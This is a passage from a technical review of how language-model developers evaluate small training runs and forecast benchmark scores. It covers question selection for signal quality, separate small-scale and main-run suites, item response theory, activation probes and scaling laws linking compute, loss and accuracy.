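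Selecting questions whose scores rise creates part of the measured improvement. If the models learned nothing on a test and the probabilities only fluctuated, the half of the questions with the largest rises would still show an average rise of 0.8 standard deviations on the checkpoints used for the selection, but none on a new model. This effect is probably modest for Morai. The team averaged over six models and compared only the first and last checkpoints, so chance would shift the ends of the curve without producing a steady climb between them. Noor fitted a straight line to each question's margin across all checkpoints and kept the questions with a positive slope, so chance could tilt the whole curve.

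The organizers hid some checkpoints to prevent this kind of overfitting, but they calculated signal quality on checkpoints that the participants had. Compliance does involve a hidden model, the web-trained one, but Morai probably used its science-trained counterpart as one of the six models for choosing the questions, which would give that counterpart an advantage. Part of the gain may well be real, since models trained on science text should improve most on the questions that such text helps to answer. Measuring that part would require choosing the questions with one group of training runs and testing them on runs with different data.

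The filter also removes questions that the six models never learned to answer or got worse at answering. If a new data mix taught a model the answers to those questions, the filtered test would miss the improvement. Morai reports that its filter tends to drop questions with long answers, and suggests updating the selection as training progresses.

The third winner, Shaikespear, found that a continuous measure can do worse than accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy had a total score of 0.75, while the length-adjusted log-probability of the correct answer scored 0.63, and compliance fell from 0.54 to 0.37. Unlike the other two teams' measures, this one ignores the wrong options, so it also rises when a model gets better only at the style of the answers. Shaikespear's best result, 0.76, came from the existing benchmark SciKnowEval. A new set of university exam questions scored only 0.35, probably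 because many of them used symbols that the original exam had defined elsewhere.

### Separate tests for small experiments and the main run

Ettinger and colleagues built OlmoBaseEval, a collection of 43 tasks, to guide decisions in developing Olmo 3. The developers compared data mixes on models with at most 1 billion parameters, trained on at most 100 billion tokens, and then had to follow much larger runs. OlmoBaseEval therefore has one suite for small experiments and another for the main run and midtraining.

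Base Easy, the suite for small experiments, covers the same difficult subjects as the main suite, Base Main. It uses Base Main tasks that come with a correct or human-written answer and calculates the bits per byte of that answer, which can improve before the model solves any of the tasks. Base Main scores answers in the usual way.

Ettinger and colleagues tested 25 small models from an earlier Olmo project and 70 public models from other developers to decide at what scales each suite is useful. Training these models took between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations. Base Easy could distinguish between models as small as those in the team's data experiments, and scores on Base Main still had room to rise at the largest sizes.

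They also grouped the tasks, because changes to the data usually target a broad ability such as coding, not one benchmark. They used 23,000 scores from the 70 public models to find which benchmarks rank models similarly, then used an algorithm that repeatedly merged the most similar groups. They moved a few tasks by hand so that each group had a single format. This produced six groups: science multiple choice, other multiple choice, written short answers, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code. Besides dropping BoolQ and moving CruxEval out of the average, they reduced noise in the code tests by generating more solutions per problem.

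A new task called BasicSkills tests simple arithmetic, reasoning and coding separately, so that a model can show progress before it can solve a full problem. Another new task measures early progress by calculating perplexity on only the hard-to-learn tokens in chat data, so that the easy ones don't dominate the average.

Olmo 3's developers did not use four benchmarks until release, so that they could check whether they had tuned the model too closely to the rest. The mathematics results show how much the choice of benchmark matters within a single ability. On the three mathematics benchmarks used in development, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 averaged 54.7 and Gaperon 8B, another open model, averaged 16.9. On DeepMind Math, one of the four held-out benchmarks, Olmo 3 scored 23.7 and Gaperon scored 34.1.

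### Which small test picks the better data?

Base Easy assumes that data which makes correct answers more probable in a small model will also make a large model better at the task. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 text collections, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds for each combination. The collections included well-known web datasets, mixtures of them, and versions with different filters or with sources such as code removed. A full training run used 100 tokens per parameter. They completed all the runs at 1 billion parameters, but at smaller sizes they stopped the second and third seeds early.

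They then measured decision accuracy, the share of the 300 pairs of collections that small models rank in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models. They ranked the larger models by accuracy averaged over the three seeds, because accuracy varied between runs on the same data, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. Models with 150 million parameters picked the better collection about 80% of the time when accuracy was averaged over the ten OLMES benchmarks. Training such a model takes about 2% of the computation used for the larger model, since its size and its training data are each 15% as large. Fitting curves to models of several sizes was no more efficient.

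The benchmarks differed greatly, and for some of them the measure mattered more than the amount of computation:

| Benchmark | How well small models predict the more accurate 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| MMLU (answer texts), ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge | Well, at very low cost |
| HellaSwag | Needs far more computation with accuracy, but over 80% correct at very low cost with answer probability |
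| HumanEval and MBPP (code) | Near chance with accuracy, about 80% with answer probability |
| GSM8K and Minerva MATH | Near chance with either measure |
| Social IQa (social situations) | Hard to predict at every size |
| BoolQ | Near chance until the small run is almost as large as the target |

"Very low cost" here can mean as little as 0.01% of the target's computation, which corresponds to a model with about 10 million parameters.

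HellaSwag had the smoothest curve in the E2LM table, but its accuracy in small models is a poor guide to which data is better. A smooth curve shows that a model is improving, but comparing datasets also requires a good signal-to-noise ratio.

Magnusson and colleagues found that the best measure for the smallest models was the plain probability of the correct answer, or the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong. On several benchmarks, measures that subtract or divide out the probability of the wrong answers, such as the margin, did no better than accuracy until the small model approached the target size. Near that size, both these measures and accuracy tended to work better than the plain probabilities.

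Magnusson and colleagues suggest that including the wrong answers' probabilities doesn't hurt because the total reflects how much text from the relevant field a model was trained on. A 10-million-parameter model learns very little biology, but if its training data contains biology, it assigns a higher probability to all four answers to a biology question. A larger model trained on the same data will learn the facts. The total is therefore useful for choosing data but a poor guide to which facts the small model has learned.

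The evidence for Base Easy is weaker in mathematics. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models predicted the ranking more than 80% of the time when the larger models were also measured by the probability of the correct answer, but the predictions were near chance when the larger models were measured by the number of problems solved. Models with 1 billion parameters solve so few of these problems that the ranking by problems solved may be mostly noise, so the near-chance result is only weak evidence against choosing mathematics data by probability.

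The 80% figure comes from models with at most 1 billion parameters and a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, and many of the 25 collections share sources. It also counts every wrong choice equally, although choosing the worse of two nearly identical collections does little harm.

### Matching the questions to the model

Base Easy and Base Main provide different tests for small experiments and the main run. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, instead adapt the questions to each checkpoint. They borrowed the idea from computerized exams that give a student harder questions after correct answers and easier ones after mistakes.

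The method uses item response theory, a branch of educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and the properties of each question together. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the question and a its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. Take two models with abilities of −0.5 and +0.5 and a question of difficulty 0. With a discrimination of 1, they succeed 38% and 62% of the time. With a discrimination of 3, they succeed 18% and 82% of the time, so the question separates them much better.

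Hofmann and colleagues estimated a and b from the published answers of 102 pretrained models, separately for each of six benchmarks. To test a new checkpoint, they repeatedly chose the question that would reveal most about it at its current estimated ability, and updated the estimate after each answer. The measure of what a question reveals is called Fisher information:

information = a² × P(correct) × (1 − P(correct))

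For a model with ability 0, a question with discrimination 2 and difficulty 0 has an information value of 1. If the difficulty is 3, the value is 0.01, because the model will almost certainly fail and the failure adds almost nothing to the estimate of its ability.

They followed six models through 61 to 94 checkpoints each. Validity in this study means that a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another benchmark of the same ability, such as ARC-Challenge and MMLU. Variation is the sum of all changes between neighboring checkpoints, divided by the overall change from first to last. To measure saturation, they calculated the rank correlation between score and training time, which falls when a benchmark stops registering progress. With 100 questions per benchmark, the averages were:

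| Method | Validity: distance between ranks (lower is better) | Variation (lower is better) | Correlation with training time (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random questions | 16.9 | 19.8 | 0.64 |
| Estimated ability, random questions | 10.6 | 17.8 | 0.71 |
| Estimated ability, adaptive questions | 8.7 | 6.1 | 0.85 |

Replacing accuracy with estimated ability accounts for most of the gain in validity, and choosing the questions adaptively accounts for most of the drop in variation. Strong models often "fail" questions with wrong answer keys, so these questions have low estimated discrimination and adaptive tests mostly avoid them. On MMLU, a random test of 100 questions contained 0.75 known errors on average, and an adaptive one contained 0.01. Late in the training of OLMo 2 7B, accuracy on 500 HellaSwag questions had stopped rising, but estimated ability kept rising.

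Hofmann and colleagues report less variation with 500 adaptive questions (4.9) than with accuracy on entire benchmarks (23.8). The second figure needs some caution, because accuracy on 500 random questions has a variation of 10.2, and using more questions should lower it, not double it. A likely cause is that the measure divides by the overall change, which gives enormous values when a model's score finishes close to where it started.

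The method also needs many earlier models' answers to every question, so it can't help with a new benchmark. Questions that none of those models solved all look equally hard, which is a problem when the new model is better than all of them. The formula also lets a weak model's probability of success fall to zero, although a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. Easier questions also won't help a checkpoint that can't yet connect answers to letters.

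Estimated ability can also hide a decline. Amber, one of the six models, gave fewer truthful answers on the TruthfulQA benchmark as pretraining went on, but its estimated ability rose when Hofmann and colleagues fitted a single ability scale to all six benchmarks. The fit gave more weight to the TruthfulQA questions that follow the general trend and less to those on which capable models do worse. Fitting each benchmark separately avoided the problem in this case. A filter that keeps only questions with rising scores could hide a decline in the same way.

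Adaptive testing also rules out a simple paired comparison of two checkpoints' answers, because the checkpoints may receive different questions. The Allen Institute for AI's *olmo-eval* software (2026) keeps the questions fixed and compares two checkpoints' answers to each one. It reports a standard error for every score and the smallest difference it can reliably distinguish from noise.

### Predicting the score without generating answers

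Tests that require long written solutions are slow, so developers run them rarely. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results of such tests from a checkpoint's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it reads a question.

The researchers had one checkpoint answer each training question eight times and recorded the question's pass rate, the share of those answers that were correct. Then they trained a probe to predict that rate from the model's activations. Their best probe is a small neural network in which each layer receives the activations from the matching layer of the language model. At later checkpoints, the language model only has to read the test questions, not answer them, and the probe estimates how often it would answer each one correctly.

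For Olmo 3 7B, an evaluation on six benchmarks took 3 minutes with the probe and about 47 minutes with generated answers. Preparing the probe took another 8.4 hours, so it saves time overall only from about the twelfth checkpoint. The savings are larger for models that reason at length, where the trained probe was 232 times as fast as generating answers.

Liu and colleagues evaluated the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). They counted a question as solved if its pass rate was at least 50%. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen solved question a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. On the checkpoint it was trained on, the probe averaged 0.79, ranging from 0.67 on MMLU to 0.92 on HumanEval. Predictions based on the loss for each question averaged 0.58. A probe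 trained on the checkpoint from step 200,000 still reached 0.75 on the final pretraining checkpoint. Results for Apertus 8B were similar.

An AUROC above 0.75 therefore means that the probe is fairly good at telling which questions a checkpoint will solve. But developers monitoring a run mainly want to know whether the average score has gone up or down. AUROC doesn't measure that, because it depends only on how the estimates rank the questions, and subtracting 20 points from every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged. A probe could also do well at every checkpoint just by detecting which questions are hard. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare it with a predictor given only the text of the question.

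Liu and colleagues' own stress test illustrates the difference. They damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights:

| Checkpoint | Actual average score (%) | Probe's estimate (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8 | 51.6 | 0.79 |
| Mild noise | 45.9 | 50.4 | 0.78 |
| Strong noise | 29.2 | 45.6 | 0.76 |

The damage lowered the actual score by more than 20 points but the probe's estimate by only 6, and AUROC hardly changed. Even on the original checkpoint, the estimate was nearly 2 points too high, so the probe can't show whether a gain of 1 or 2 points is real.

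On undamaged checkpoints, the probe estimated the full score more accurately than a small random sample of questions did. When both used the same computing time over 50 evaluations, the probe's error on MMLU was 1.6 points, against 3.2 for a 2% sample. The comparison is less meaningful for short tests, since 2% of the 64 HumanEval test problems is just one problem.

Liu and colleagues propose the probe as a warning signal that takes little compute and can be checked often, and the stress test supports that use for large failures. The probe is less suited to finding the first signs of an ability, because they trained it on pass rates from generated answers, and those rates are all zero for problems that a checkpoint never solves.

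## How well does loss predict benchmark scores?

Developers can't extrapolate a mathematics score from a small model that solves no problems, but they can still measure its loss, and the losses of small models can predict those of large ones well. Marin, an open project that trains language models, registered in advance a forecast of the final loss of the largest model in its Delphi series. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less computation than the training run. If every loss corresponded to one benchmark score, developers could use such a forecast to predict a model's score in mathematics or science before paying to train it.

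### Models with equal loss often score alike

A small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a large model trained briefly. Xia and colleagues (2023) and Du and colleagues (2024) found that models with the same loss also tend to get similar benchmark scores, as Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) recount in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that plotting scores against a simple transformation of the loss gives a nearly straight line.

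Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, proposed a formula for the average error over many benchmarks:

average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

L is the loss on a fixed web text, and ε is the error of a model that has learned nothing useful. With invented values of ε = 0.70, k = 2.5 and γ = 1, lowering the loss from 3.0 to 2.5 reduces the error from 58% to 49%, and lowering it to 2.0 reduces the error to 36%. The same drop in loss reduces the error more when the loss is already low. Gadre and colleagues fitted such curves to models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and forecast the average error of two large runs from experiments that used 20 times less computation.

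Loss can also correlate closely with scores on single benchmarks. In *ShapleyLaw* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, the correlation between pretraining loss and accuracy was between −0.91 and −0.997 on six English benchmarks. But such correlations are to be expected, because models in a scaling study improve at nearly everything as they grow. The amount of computation would correlate with accuracy as well. A harder test is whether two models that reach the same loss in different ways also get the same score.

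Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) ran such a test. According to the summary in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), they found that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if the pretraining data stays the same, even when the models differ in size, architecture, tokenizer or training settings such as the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues checked this in their own comparison of two designs that place the normalization layers (components that keep a network's internal values in a stable range) at different points. When they plotted accuracy on easy benchmarks such as ARC-Easy against loss, models of both designs fell on one curve. These models had at most 134 million parameters, so the check provides little evidence about harder abilities.

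The curve relating loss to benchmark score can also have a flat part. Du and colleagues found that MMLU scores stay at chance until the loss falls below a threshold, so loss predicts the score only below that threshold. If the threshold were 2.3, two checkpoints with losses of 2.6 and 2.4 could both score 25%, which is chance on MMLU. The threshold depends on familiarity with the answer format as well as on the subject matter, since much weaker models can score above chance after practice with the format.

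### Equal loss on different data

How well loss predicts benchmark scores depends on the text used to measure the loss, because models trained on different data do well on different texts. Lourie, Hu and Cho showed this using models that Gadre and colleagues had trained either on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, or on RedPajama, a mixture that also includes code. Both groups of models followed the same curve when HellaSwag accuracy was plotted against loss on C4. But when it was plotted against loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed far better, because they reached the same accuracy at a much higher loss.

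The two plots showed the same HellaSwag scores against loss on different validation texts. A model that has seen little code predicts code badly, so its loss is higher when measured on code, but this doesn't affect its ability to continue an everyday story. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, changing the validation text reversed which training data looked better. RedPajama looked better than C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4, but worse when they measured it on code.

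Losses on different texts are still related. Brandfonbrener, Anand and Vyas (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a shifted power law links them:

loss on text 2 ≈ K × (loss on text 1 − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are constants that shift the curve. The relation held between the training losses of models trained with equal computation on two datasets, even when one dataset was all code and the other contained none. It also held between a model's training loss and its loss on a benchmark's text. A developer can convert one loss into another, but must fit a separate curve for each pair of texts.

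Models trained on the same data can reach the same loss and still perform differently on downstream tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that larger models did better on these tasks than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. They also deliberately trained some models to reach a given loss with weights that transfer badly, and these did worse than normally trained models at that loss. They argue that many settings of the weights predict the training text equally well, and that the usual optimizers tend to find settings that also work on other tasks. The differences were clearest when the loss was close to its lowest possible value, where models' losses barely differ and other properties of the weights account for more of the remaining variation in downstream performance.

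A more recent study offers a weaker apparent exception. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens and varied the training task, such as by replacing some input tokens with random ones or having the model predict text backward. The model with the lowest loss (3.79) averaged 42.9% on five benchmarks. The model with the best average, 43.3%, had only the fourth-lowest loss of the eight (3.87). But nearly all of that 0.4-point lead comes from COPA, where the two models scored 60% and 58%. COPA's usual test set has 100 questions, so the lead amounts to about two answers. All seven altered training methods beat ordinary training on both loss and average accuracy.

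Lourie, Cho and colleagues distinguish research that changes the model from research that changes the data. Developers who change the model and keep the data can compare designs by loss, because the design that reaches a given loss with less compute also reaches the corresponding abilities with less compute. They don't need to know in advance what those abilities are. Developers who change the data can't rely on loss in the same way, because the new data changes which abilities go with which loss. For them, tests on the tasks themselves, such as the bits per byte of correct answers, are the better guide.

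### A forecast in two steps

With fixed training data, a developer can forecast a benchmark score by predicting a loss from the amount of training computation and then predicting accuracy from that loss. Meta used such a forecast for its Llama 3 models. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) developed one with a "ladder" of small models of increasing size. Both forecasts used the task loss, the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions, instead of the loss on general text.

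A common formula for the loss is

task loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain with an unlimited amount of both. If D grows in proportion to N, the formula reduces to a curve in the total computation C, of the form E + K ÷ C^a. An S-shaped curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, then converts loss into accuracy:

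accuracy = floor + gain ÷ (1 + e^(k × (task loss − midpoint)))

The floor is the accuracy from guessing, and the floor plus the gain is the curve's maximum accuracy. The midpoint is the loss at which accuracy has risen by half the gain, and k determines how steeply accuracy rises there.

Suppose a ladder of small models gives these two curves for a benchmark with four options:

task loss = 0.4 + 1.2 × (C ÷ 10²⁰)^(−0.15)

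accuracy = 25% + 65% ÷ (1 + e^(6 × (task loss − 1.0)))

| Computation (operations) | Task loss (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.60 | 26.7% |
| 10²¹ | 1.25 | 36.9% |
| 10²² | 1.00 | 57.4% |
| 10²³ | 0.83 | 73.1% |

Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by less than the one before, while accuracy barely moves at first and later jumps by 20 points. The effect of an error in the forecast loss depends on where it falls on the curve relating loss to accuracy. If the forecast loss is 0.05 nats too high at 10²² operations, the forecast accuracy drops by 5 points, but the same error at 10²⁰ operations changes it by less than half a point. Accuracy forecasts are most sensitive to such errors in the middle of the curve, where a developer most wants to know the outcome.

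Marin's ladder predicted a loss with an error of only 0.2%, but it ran up to billions of parameters. The first curve is harder to fit with much smaller models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on larger ones. They found no regular curve when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are especially sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tunes the small models poorly, their measured losses will be too high, which changes the shape of the whole curve.

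Even with good tuning, the forecasts became unreliable far beyond the measured sizes. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the curve repeatedly, each time to a fresh set of 128 runs. The fitted curves were similar near the data, but the estimates of E, which controls the curve far beyond the data, varied greatly.

The second curve adds errors. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested two-step forecasts on a large set of models they trained at Apple. The largest used 6.7 times as much computation as any model in the fit. The forecasts missed the true accuracy by an average of 4.7 points when the second curve was S-shaped and 4.4 points when it was a straight line. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the misses to errors that build up from one step to the next, since task loss tracked accuracy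 closely on the models used for fitting.

But accumulation can't be the only cause. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used S-shaped curves to predict accuracy from the true loss at the later checkpoint, so the first step added no error. The predictions were still off by 3.56 points on average over 66 tasks. Part of this error probably arose because they fitted one curve per task to models trained on 24 different datasets, although equal loss on different data doesn't imply equal ability. The error was about four times as large for two outside model families, Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid, as for new seeds of familiar runs.

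### Eighteen tasks out of 46

The average error that Gadre and colleagues predicted is smooth partly because irregularities on single tasks cancel out. Lourie, Hu and Cho went back to the 46 tasks behind that work and plotted each one separately. They looked for a close fit to a simple formula:

score = a × e^(c × x) + b

Here x is the validation loss or perplexity, and the formula makes the score a straight-line function of a transformed x. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted closely. They sorted the other 28 into groups:

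| Behavior | What happens as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | The score gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | The score changes direction |
| Noisy | The score improves but scatters widely |
| Trendless | The score shows no direction |
| Breakthrough | The score stays flat, then rises sharply |

Loss can still carry information about tasks in this 61%. Scores on breakthrough tasks still go with loss, and an S-shaped curve might describe them well once some models are past the rise. But nobody can tell from models on the flat part where the rise will come or how high it will go. More questions or more training runs may make scores on noisy tasks more regular, which would help because a forecast can't be more exact than the measured scores. Inverse and nonmonotonic tasks are the most serious problem for predicting scores from loss, because a lower loss may go with a lower score.

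The label also depends on the experiment. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared their results on ten of the tasks with results from DataDecide, a set of models that Magnusson and colleagues built to compare datasets. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy changed direction as loss fell in the older models but improved along a clean curve in the DataDecide models. The two projects used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, the older models showed a trend but the DataDecide models did not, apparently because their losses covered too narrow a range. MMLU scores improved with lower loss in both projects, but the amount of noise and the shape of the curve differed.

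A benchmark's predictability can change with the data, prompt and answer options, so a developer who finds a published curve for CommonsenseQA has to check it again with those of the planned run. The 39% figure also comes from a single collection of models and tasks, though Lourie, Hu and Cho point out that its datasets and benchmarks are standard.

### Why the wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on more than the probability the model gives the right answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* by following individual questions through each calculation from the log-probability of the right answer to accuracy.

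Suppose a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and one wrong answer 1%, and the remaining options have almost none. A larger model gives the right answer 4% and the same wrong answer 5%. The usual calculations then produce these results:

| Quantity | Smaller model | Larger model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right answer | −3.91 | −3.22 | Better |
| Probability of the right answer | 2% | 4% | Better |
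| Its share of the probability on the options | 67% | 44% | Worse |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.62 | Worse |
| Accuracy on this question | 1 | 0 | Worse |

The probability of the right answer has doubled, so the task loss on this question has fallen by 0.69 nats. But the wrong answer's probability has risen even more, and the model now picks it. Someone who forecast the right answer's probability perfectly could still have wrongly predicted that the model would answer correctly.

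Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly several measures of performance correlated with pretraining compute. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities doesn't affect a rank correlation, because the order of the models stays the same. Dividing by the total probability of the options makes the score also depend on the wrong answers, and the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40%. The share was lower still for accuracy, which records only whether the right answer has the highest probability. The measures mostly ranked in the same order on the other benchmarks.

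Using the Brier score, a continuous measure, barely improved the relation. All-or-nothing metrics, which have been blamed for sudden jumps in scores, therefore don't fully explain the problem. A continuous metric reflects small changes in each option's share of the options' total probability, but the right answer's original probability can't be recovered from those shares.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together on several benchmarks, but at the same probability for the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones could differ by several orders of magnitude. To forecast accuracy from these probabilities, a developer would need a separate curve for every wrong option of every question, and it is unclear whether anyone can fit those curves well enough to extrapolate them.

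They also argue that these movements don't cancel when averaged over questions, because a shift from one wrong answer to another affects accuracy only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. The argument rules out automatic cancellation, but the benchmark score can still follow a smooth curve if answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong in stable proportions as models grow. Krajewski and colleagues found smooth curves on all twelve of their benchmarks. The per-question correlations also exaggerate the irregularity somewhat, since accuracy on one question has only two values and only seven or eight checkpoints were available for some of the families.

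### Forecasts that use other evidence

A ladder of small models is expensive to train, and all of them may be too small for benchmark scores to start rising. Observational scaling laws instead use hundreds of models already released by other developers. Researchers summarize each model's scores on standard benchmarks in a few numbers, called principal capability measures. Within a model family, these numbers rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a weighted sum of them predicts performance on a harder task. This method can forecast a family whose models all score at chance on that task, because stronger models from other families show where scores begin to rise.

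Marin's benchmark forecasts for Delphi combine such evidence with an ordinary scaling law. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the forecasters had to use outside models to fit the relationship between loss and accuracy, because every model in the Delphi ladder scored at chance.

Models from other developers have had different amounts of training on test-like tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that such training can make scores look more predictable while mixing in changes over time. Post-training also changes scores without adding pretraining computation. The study therefore groups models with similar amounts of pretraining and estimates the accuracy attainable at each level. This estimate is useful for planning, but it reflects what developers have achieved with a given amount of pretraining,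 and a particular base model may fall well short of it.

To forecast when a model family will gain a skill that its small models lack, Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the small models on varying amounts of task data and fitted a law that includes the amount. Fine-tuning lets weaker models score above chance, so the researchers could see how the point where scores begin to rise moves as they use less data. Setting the amount to zero in the law gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning. The forecast assumes that the trend continues down to zero examples. However, a few examples may abruptly remove a difficulty with the answer format, so the trend could change near zero.

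Hu and colleagues tried to use information that the average loss discards. They trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on 144 DataDecide runs to forecast a model's later accuracy from its earlier scores and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of a fixed text. Given the scores from the first 20% of a new run, NeuNeu predicted the scores for the remaining 80%.

NeuNeu's average error over the 66 tasks was 1.99 points, 44% less than the 3.56 points of the S-shaped curves. When Hu and colleagues used the forecasts to predict which of two models would finish ahead, NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time and the S-shaped curves about 64%. NeuNeu also worked on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, although it was trained only on data from models with at most 1 billion.

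Token probabilities account for only a small part of that improvement, however. Hu and colleagues also tested versions of the network with less information. Averaging their results on the ten OLMES benchmarks gives:

| Method | Information it uses | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve | True average loss at the later checkpoint | 3.6 |
| Neural network | Earlier scores | 2.1 |
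| Neural network | Earlier scores and average token probabilities | 2.8 |
| NeuNeu | Earlier scores and single token probabilities | 1.8 |

A network given no losses achieved about four fifths of the gain over the S-shaped curve. A run's earlier scores were the most useful information for predicting its later ones, and the S-shaped curve doesn't use them. Adding single token probabilities lowered the error by another 0.3 points, while adding the average instead raised it. This supports the claim that averaging hides useful information, but it doesn't make token probabilities the main reason for the 44% gain. NeuNeu also needs a run that has already started, so it can't replace a forecast from small models when a developer is deciding whether to begin one.

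### From computation straight to accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues left out the loss altogether. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, mostly web text with some code and mathematics, and related accuracy directly to computation:

−ln Q = A ÷ C^α

Q is the accuracy, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

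Q = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Suppose a model trained with 10²¹ operations scores 40% on a test with four options. Then Q is 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 0.20, and −ln Q is 1.61. If α is 0.2, ten times as much computation divides −ln Q by 10^0.2, or 1.58. That makes −ln Q 1.02 and Q 0.36, so the predicted accuracy is 52%. Another tenfold increase raises the prediction to 65%. The curve rises slowly, then faster, then levels off as it approaches 100%, so it has the required S shape with only two constants to fit.

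On the same models for which the two-step forecasts missed by 4 to 5 points, this formula missed by an average of 1.5. A separate table for all twelve benchmarks gives an average error of 2.0 points, from 0.5 on SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. For runs with different ratios of tokens to parameters, Krajewski and colleagues used separate terms for the two:

−ln Q = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

That version had an average error of 1.8 points on held-out runs, which were either larger than the runs used for the fit or trained on more tokens per parameter.

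These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate only a modest distance. The largest model used less than seven times the computation of any model in the fit, whereas Marin extrapolated the loss over a factor of 300 in computation. The constants are also specific to one training recipe and data mixture. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 alone, the general benchmarks still followed the formula, but scores in mathematics and code stayed at chance. They also excluded from the fit every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because the small scores were too noisy. The direct law therefore has no data to fit for an ability that none of the small models shows.

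Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford tackled that case by making the benchmark easier. They gave models partial help with each problem and measured how accuracy rose with the amount of help. In one method, the prompt contains the first part of a worked solution. In another, it contains the whole solution with some of the words hidden. A third lets a stronger model, which has the solution in its prompt, influence the choice of each token:

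combined score of a token = score from the tested model + H × score from the stronger model

H is the level of help, and at H = 0 the tested model works alone. Accuracy turned out to rise smoothly with H, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. This allowed the researchers to fit one curve to both:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃))

Here σ is the logistic function, F is a flat minimum for models that can't yet do the task, and L and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-curve. The results with help show the shape of the curve, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

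The Delphi models show why this is useful. Those trained with fewer than 10²² operations solve only 0.5 to 2% of the GSM8K problems, while the largest, trained with 10²³, solves 25.9%. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations predicted a score 13 points too low for the largest model, and adding models up to 10²² operations improved the prediction by only one point. When the stronger model was used, a curve fitted to the same small models came within 3 points.

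Across several model families and three benchmarks, help reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. Some forecasts from the ordinary curves were extremely inaccurate. One curve, fitted to the two smallest Qwen 2.5 models, predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would solve nearly 100% of a set of competition problems, but that model solved 12%. The two small models had both scored near zero, which is compatible with almost any later rise.

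The comparison somewhat favors the new method. The main results leave out families in which every model already scored above zero, which would give an ordinary curve more informative scores to fit. The ordinary curves also could not level off below 100%. The new method's forecasts depended on repeated training runs. With three seeds at most levels of computation, the average error on GSM8K was 3.3 points, but with only the original run at each level it was 10.2. Part of the success therefore comes from averaging out chance differences between small models, which requires extra training.

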